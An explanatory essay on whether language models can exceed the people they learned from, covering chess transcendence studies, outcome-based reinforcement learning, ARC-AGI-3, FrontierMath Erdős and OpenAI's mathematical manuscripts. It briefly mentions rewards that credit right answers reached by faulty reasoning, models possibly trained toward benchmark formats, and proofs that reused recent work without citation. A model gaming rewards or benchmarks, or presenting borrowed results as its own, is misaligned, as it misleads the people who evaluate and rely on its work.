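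The network that adds on a clock is a better candidate for the highest tier, since one mechanism produces all 12,769 answers. But a pocket calculator also uses one compact mechanism, and few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network learned its method, whereas engineers built the calculator's. Block similarly credited his machine's clever replies to its programmers. If that is the difference, understanding depends on where a mechanism came from. An engineer could copy the finished network onto a chip, and the chip would add just as reliably without having learned anything.

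The taxi model is harder to classify. Someone who can draw every street in Manhattan but sometimes loses track of where she is understands how the city is laid out, but would be a poor driver. Beckmann and Queloz, in later work with Freitas, take roughly this view of the random-walk network. They propose asking how a network represents its surroundings, keeps track of its position and chooses a move, instead of asking whether it has a world model. This approach gives up a simple yes or no about understanding, but it is much more relevant to whether the network can navigate reliably.

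## Can a model outdo the people it learned from?

A model trained to match human text isn't necessarily limited to the ability of the people who wrote the text, in the way that a student who copies homework can't expect a better mark than the best of the people he copies. This is true even of a base model, which hasn't been trained in the other ways developers now use.

### Predicting a text and writing it

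In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Someone who writes the line "2773, 47, 59" picks 47 and 59 and multiplies them. Someone who sees only "2773" has to factor it to predict the rest, which takes longer. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still write the line instantly, but nobody has a practical way to predict how it ends.

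A model that could factor such numbers would have a lower loss on this list than one that couldn't. So better prediction keeps lowering the loss even after a model has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky admits that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers. One commenter under the original post objected that what a loss function favors "in principle tells you very little about what the system will do". Another doubted that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could predict that well. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who say that imitating human text can't give a model abilities humans lack. He is right that imitation doesn't limit a model to human abilities, and the commenters are right that this doesn't show that any model has exceeded them.

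Better prediction doesn't automatically give better answers, either. Yudkowsky notes that predicting which mistakes a person will make can take more skill than making them. But if one writer in three gets a date wrong, a model that samples from perfect predictions of what those writers would say will also get it wrong one time in three. To do better than its sources, it needs to choose among its predictions differently or learn from something other than text.

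### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla play chess. Anna always blunders in position 1, Ben in position 2 and Carla in position 3. Each finds the right move in the other two positions. If a model trains on equal numbers of their games, two-thirds of its examples for each position show the right move, and the other third show one player's blunder. The model learns to give these moves probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

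At a sampling temperature of 1, the model plays the right move two times in three, just like the players. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right move rises to 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote, so the model can avoid mistakes that every player sometimes makes, because here the most common move is always the right one.

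This works only because the three players make different mistakes. If Anna and Ben made the same blunder in position 1, the model would give that blunder a probability of 2/3, and lowering the temperature would make it blunder there every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the idea by training small language models on real chess games from the website Lichess. They gave the models the games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules or a board. Each model trained only on games by players up to a certain rating, a number that goes up when a player beats strong opponents. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

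At a temperature of 0.001, the model that learned from players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of 1450 to 1500, and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both models beat the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can't outscore its best expert at a temperature of 1 when every expert is equally likely to supply each answer, because its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores.

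The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Even at the low temperature, only 30 percent of moves matched Stockfish's first choice, up from 23 percent, which fits the idea that the model improved mainly by avoiding occasional blunders.

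A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not exceed them. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the players' moves varied in positions that occur in many games. The moves varied least in the data that included the stronger players. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Presumably the stronger players tend to overlook the same things, so a vote among them can't correct those mistakes.

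An imitator can therefore beat all of its sources, but in this study it did so only by removing their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues say this is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of a human expert. In their example, in each position, at least two of the three players already knew the right move.

However, a model can learn the right answer even when most of the writers it learned from are wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used simulated writers who described a fictional world. In one test, each writer was right about only a fifth of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of these writers still answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 writers give the same right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually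 the most common.

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, which makes voting less reliable. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do better than every writer if people write mostly about what they know. In that case, lawyers write most of the text about law, so the model's most likely answer to a legal question is a lawyer's answer.

Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model might answer a question that none of its sources could. Suppose one writer knows which firm employs Ana and another knows which city the firm is in. Neither knows which city Ana works in, but a model that has learned from both might. They argue that this is possible if it is simpler for a network to learn the separate facts and a way of combining them than to memorise every combination. This would go beyond voting, because nobody in the training data gave the answer.

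### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning on outcomes uses information that no writer supplied, namely whether the model's own answer was right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several results that a program can score automatically, including correct answers, passed software tests and valid proofs. In one common version of the method, a round of training has these steps:

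1. The model receives a problem, such as the one about the number of slices in four pizzas, and samples a group of attempts. Each attempt contains some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt 1 point if its answer is right (48) and 0 points if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is called the attempt's advantage.
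4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in the others less probable.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, on this problem or another.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The scoring program checks only the final answer, so an attempt that reaches 48 by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one that reaches it by sound reasoning.

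This makes it less accurate to say that a model "samples from historical text". The program still draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but those probabilities now also depend on which of the model's own attempts succeeded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the method as a single loop that generates the data and trains on it. A way of reasoning that is rare on the web can become the model's usual one if it keeps leading to right answers.

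The method also benefits from an asymmetry like those in Yudkowsky's list. Finding the factors of 2773 is hard, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 47 by 59. Developers can therefore train a model on problems they couldn't solve themselves, as long as they can recognise a right answer.

But the model can learn only from the attempts it makes. Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that if every attempt in a group fails, all the scores equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1 percent of the time. So the method helps least with problems the model can't yet solve.

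### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models and gave both many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

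1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 2 percent success rate will almost certainly fail on a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Training can therefore improve a model's score on the first attempt and lower its score over a hundred. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
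|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 48% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems that the model solved on its first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

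Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Yue and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone making 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of getting the right one at least once. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the collection of school problems, and for five of six in the AIME, excluding one unclear case. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

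Yue and colleagues also found that a base model gave high probabilities to its trained version's solutions, so it could well have written them itself. They conclude that current training of this kind doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning.

They got a different result from distillation, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. A small model trained this way solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Imitation had widened the range of problems the model could solve, which reinforcement learning had narrowed. This doesn't fit well with the view that imitation produces only shallow skills, although the stronger model's skills came partly from reinforcement learning.

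A model could still outdo the people it learned from. A solution can be within a base model's range even if no person has ever written it, because the model combines what it has learned in new ways. Yue and colleagues note that even choosing tokens completely at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Reinforcement learning could make a model better than any human by making its rare best attempts common, without extending its range.

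For most users, this would also be a real improvement. Someone who asks the base model in the table for 100 solutions to problem B will probably get a correct one, but will have to find it among at least 90 wrong ones.

### Later results

Several studies have since found the same trade-off. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test, costing about three dollars, in which training improved a 14-billion-parameter model's first attempts by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score over 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. The model may have lost just one problem, since these are the scores for 20 and 19 problems out of 30, though the write-up calls the result decisive. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally. The trained model settles on one approach to them, which may be wrong, and stops producing the attempts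 that used to succeed.

Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the range of problems models could solve. Across five models, it lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then tried a method that finds problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model can solve, trains the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applies reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. Training can therefore extend a model's range beyond that of its base model, but this gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the models also imitated the teacher's solutions.

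Other researchers think reinforcement learning can widen the range without a teacher if training continues for long enough. This is the main claim of *ProRL*, a 2025 paper, and Cai and colleagues also mention evidence for it from longer, carefully controlled training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond its base model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making existing skills more reliable can itself produce a new ability. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability

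0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

If training raises the model's probability of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.7, it solves the five-step problem with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. That makes it about 70 times as likely to succeed as before, without learning any new kind of step.

To test this, they trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They then gave the models problems with two to five operations. After training, the models found solutions they previously couldn't, though they also got worse at some problems. Their success rate on the longer problems was close to the product of their success rates on the individual steps.

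Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails at it in every one of a large number of attempts, such as 128. But a model with a success rate of 0.0024 has about a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92 percent chance in 1,024. Whether the training counts as having created the ability to solve the five-step problem therefore depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets.

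On longer problems, the distinction stops mattering in practice. With 20 steps, the base model would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts and the trained model about once in 1,250. The base model could in principle have produced the solution, but nobody would ever have seen it. Unlike the base model, the trained model succeeds often enough on these problems to learn from its successes.

This argument assumes that a model can already carry the result of one step into the next. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems, each of which used the previous answer. Some models had seen worked examples of two-part chains, and reinforcement learning then made them better at chains of three to five parts. Models that had seen no chains did not improve, although they could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement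 learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Wang's models may have managed without special examples because they were general language models, which had presumably seen many calculations with several steps.

Most of these experiments use small open models, because researchers need both the base model and the version trained from it. Developers of the strongest systems rarely release the base model, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to those systems.

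### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience, because human data can't take them beyond what people already know. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", which holds that methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Training on the internet let developers use enormous amounts of computing power, but the internet is finite, and the world is far larger than what people have recorded about it.

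Javed gives the example of a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody has recordings to train it on, and experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before they could produce any. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those recordings. Sutton and Javed object to artificial training data for the same reason, since people have to decide what good data looks like.

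Sutton says there is no conflict in principle between starting with prior knowledge and learning more. When Patel, the interviewer, mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play Go without any human games, Sutton says the result could have gone either way, because prior knowledge can help. He objects that in practice, people who value human knowledge tend to neglect learning. This helps explain why he doubts that imitation is a good starting point, though Patel thinks it is obviously a useful one.

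Reinforcement learning on outcomes partly answers Sutton's complaint, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But people still choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers, and the learning usually ends when the developer releases the model. Sutton finds it absurd to say a system has PhD-level expertise when its parameters never change while people use it. That is a good reason to want a system that keeps learning, but it doesn't rule out that a finished model is already better than its sources. The chess models were better than theirs, even though their parameters didn't change during a game.

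### Reasoning by imitation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that a model can reason by imitating how people reason. Reasoning models try different approaches and correct themselves using what they have already written. Kempt and Lavie think this counts as reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information, even if the model doesn't understand the subject. People do something similar when they use a rule of thumb without knowing why it works, and children learn many ways of reasoning by copying others.

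They think "stochastic parrot" suited earlier models but should now be dropped, because a reasoning model can use an intermediate result to reach the next one, whereas a parrot learns nothing from its own remarks. They also worry that the phrase leads people to underestimate what these systems can do, and so to be careless about the risks. They add that the phrase wrongly implies that reasoning unlike ours must be worse.

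Kempt and Lavie still call this reasoning brittle. They say the models lack common sense and a connection to the world, so the models can confuse two cases that look alike in text but have different causes. One wrong step can also spoil everything that follows.

Their paper makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. The Othello and taxi experiments found internal maps in networks that had learned only from sequences of moves, which weakens the idea that a system trained on text must lack any picture of the situation. The Qwen3 reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested stayed accurate after a long series of wrong answers, so one mistake doesn't always lead to more.

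"Imitation" also doesn't fully describe how these models learned to reason. Kempt and Lavie themselves attribute the jump in problem-solving to reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that led to a right answer whether or not a person would have written them. Such rewards are easy to provide for a sum or a computer program, but much harder for advice on how to tell a friend that her business is failing. A model's reasoning about people may therefore depend more on imitation than its mathematics does. Kempt and Lavie expect some of the worst errors in such areas, where a conclusion can look logical and still be very wrong.

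## How do the strongest systems handle unfamiliar problems?

Researchers have tested the strongest systems of 2026 on newly invented video games and on mathematical questions that nobody had answered. Experiments on small models can't show how these systems handle problems that have no precedent in their training text. If the systems only imitate text in a shallow way, they should fail at such problems however well they do on familiar ones, whereas novelty alone should reduce their performance only a little if their competence is robust.

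### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine rules the player discovered in earlier ones.

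The designers tried to make stored knowledge useless. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They treated two games as too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs combined. The 110 games used for scoring are private, and their rules overlap little with those of the 25 public ones.

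The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished it. So every game has been solved by somebody, but many people failed at some games.

A system's score for a level is

(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person took and *a* is the number the system took. A system that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 scores 1 percent. The testers stop a system at five times the human number, so one that finished every level just before the cutoff would score only 4 percent overall. One that finished every level with 26 percent more actions than people would score about 63 percent. The scores therefore don't show what share of the games a system solved.

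### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the highest-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50 percent (according to the paper's April revision). Systems that excelled at programming were failing at games that untrained people usually finish within minutes, as people who think language models are only shallow imitators would have predicted.

The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. Its predecessor had scored 0.43 percent, so Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the result "scandalously bad and scandalously good". Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September with the standard test software.

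Developers may have achieved some of this by training models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 3 for green and 6 for magenta while solving a puzzle. The benchmark uses those codes, but the prompt didn't mention them or the benchmark.

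Similar evidence exists for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8. Its overall gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same kind, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

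The shallow-imitation view predicts the drop on less familiar combinations. But a system can't learn what the keys do in a private game with new rules by practising on similar games. At most, it can learn a good way of finding out, as Lampinen's agent did from the expert's recordings. The rise in scores is therefore evidence of some transferable competence, though the Witness results suggest that this competence is narrower than the scores imply.

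Astra's notes give a better idea of how it plays. The standard software lets a model choose notes to carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes one that reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes list the effect of each control or a sequence of planned changes. These notes resemble the board that researchers found inside Othello-GPT, except that Astra writes its record down, in a shorthand it made up for the game.

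### The same model with a better memory

Testers need software, called a harness, that passes each picture to the model and each move back to the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it condenses long histories using a feature that OpenAI designed for its models. These are Astra's scores at four settings for how much it reasons:

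| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the gap comes from what the software lets it keep. With the standard harness, Astra has to put everything it will need into its notes, and it evidently leaves some out. A person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would also play worse, so this isn't a clear case of fragility. Still, ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should manage with the notes alone.

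The 99.9 percent result is harder to explain if Astra only imitates text, because keeping its earlier reasoning can't give a model a rule it never worked out. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

Other harnesses help by including knowledge of the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. In that case, people had supplied part of the strategy, and it didn't transfer. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wants to rule out harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

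Those settings had already caused a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the model could solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official leaderboard results. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3 percent, nearly five times the official 7.8 percent. Since the title describes a tripling, the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

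*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change in what the software shows an agent as a change in the test. By that standard, the fair comparison is Astra's score of 62.7 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Many reports compared 99.9 with 7.8 instead, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are much simpler than most real work.

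### Unpublished and unsolved mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI describes the hardest level, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics and keeps the problems unpublished. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of it, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI later corrected many of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 percent for the company's new model.

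Someone who thinks language models only imitate text shallowly would have expected scores to stay low, because the solutions weren't available to copy. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a system might succeed by combining known techniques. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, and its funding became public only after the company had achieved a record score on the benchmark.

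Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because there is no complete solution to remember. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

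In the main test, each of five models got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300. Astra settled two (3 percent), and the other four models settled none.

The researchers gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Over all attempts, including the main test, it settled 5 of the 68 at a total cost of more than $220,000. The researchers varied the budgets, the software and the number of attempts, so the result isn't a benchmark score.

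The oldest of the five solved problems is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest number in a set of *n* numbers can't be less than some fixed fraction of 2*ⁿ*. Before Astra, the best known construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small, so the conjecture is false. Two of its four attempts succeeded, but they cost $405 and $1,384, so neither counts towards the $300 score.

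Astra couldn't have recited these proofs, since nobody had written them. It also settled one of the other conjectures in all six attempts. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six proofs use three different arguments, which a system that only retrieved stored text wouldn't produce. The five results count against the strongest version of the parrot claim. They count less against the view that models recombine what people have written, because new proofs often rearrange existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method.

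The many failures are also hard to interpret, because a system could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier proof by an OpenAI model that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

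### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group settled a different problem, the model would have solved about 9 percent of them. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who had written one of the proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal".

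If the results hold up, they are much stronger evidence of competence on new problems than five Erdős conjectures. But that is still uncertain:

- Computers had checked only about 42 percent of the main results in Lean when Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) described the release. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.
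- OpenAI says that one prompt to one agent produced nearly every paper. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.
- Some papers are hard to check because even experts can't follow them. One mathematician said he would have thrown a paper about one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin", as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) recounts.

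A correct proof may also rely more on people's earlier work than it seems to. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

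When a proof uses other people's ideas, it's harder to say how unfamiliar the problem was to the model. That doesn't make the proof shallow, since mathematicians use other people's ideas all the time.

### Contaminated tests and unreliable work

Some older scores have lost much of their value as evidence of competence. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a system repairs a fault in real software and a program tests the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Those who think models understand and those who think they only imitate would both predict high scores on those problems, so the scores favour neither view.

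The audit also found flaws that made scores too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct repairs. Failures on those flawed tests aren't evidence of shallow imitation either. Passing one may even suggest that a system has seen the original repair, since that would make it more likely to produce the one version the test accepts.

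METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. In late 2025, it initially estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50 percent success rate, but tasks of only 27 minutes with an 80 percent success rate.

LeCun's calculation for long tasks already implies some gap. If the model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute, the ratio of the two lengths would be

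ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

and the model would complete 93-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. The measured length was less than a third of that. So the model must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones. This fits a mixture of reliable and unreliable skills better than it fits uniformly robust competence. It doesn't fit pure imitation well either, unless the long tasks happened to be the familiar ones.

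The gap may be different for newer models, but METR's tasks are too short to measure it well. In May 2026, METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 50 percent of the time is at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The strongest systems are also weak at research that no program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

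We would expect the engineering from a robustly competent model and the rejections from a shallow imitator. Reinforcement learning on outcomes may explain the difference, since a program can check whether code runs but not whether a finding is worth publishing. However, two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than Astra.

### Marcus and the role of tools

Gary Marcus was one of the critics who called rumours of AGI's arrival exaggerated, and in September 2026 he disputed that Astra is AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop also says there isn't enough evidence to call it AGI. These objections don't settle whether language models only imitate text, because a system can fall short of general intelligence and still be much more than a shallow imitator.

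In a 2025 essay, Marcus argued that the strongest systems increasingly rely on symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, to get past the limits of pure language models. ARC Prize describes a case that seems to support him. In a maze game with guards, one harness let Astra run programs, and Astra wrote one to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. These programs did much of the calculation.

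One reply is that Astra had to work out how the guards move before it could write a program to predict where they would go. It then compared the predictions with what happened in the game. The tool made its calculations more reliable, but nobody had given it the rules.

Another reply is that some systems succeed without tools. OpenAI says its model that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems wrote its proofs without running any code. ARC Prize's standard harness doesn't provide tools either. But according to the foundation's paper, a model could be using its company's tools out of sight, so the 62.7 percent doesn't completely rule out Marcus's explanation.

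Even if tools aren't needed, these successes don't show that imitation alone is enough. All the systems had further training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on outcomes, and they write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Base models, which have had only pretraining, do much worse. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that, as of March 2026, the latest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's puzzles from 2019, on which Opus 5 later scored 97.5 percent. This comparison doesn't establish the foundation's conclusion that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training text. A base model also hasn't been trained to work through a puzzle step by step, and it may have learned more than it can use in a single answer.
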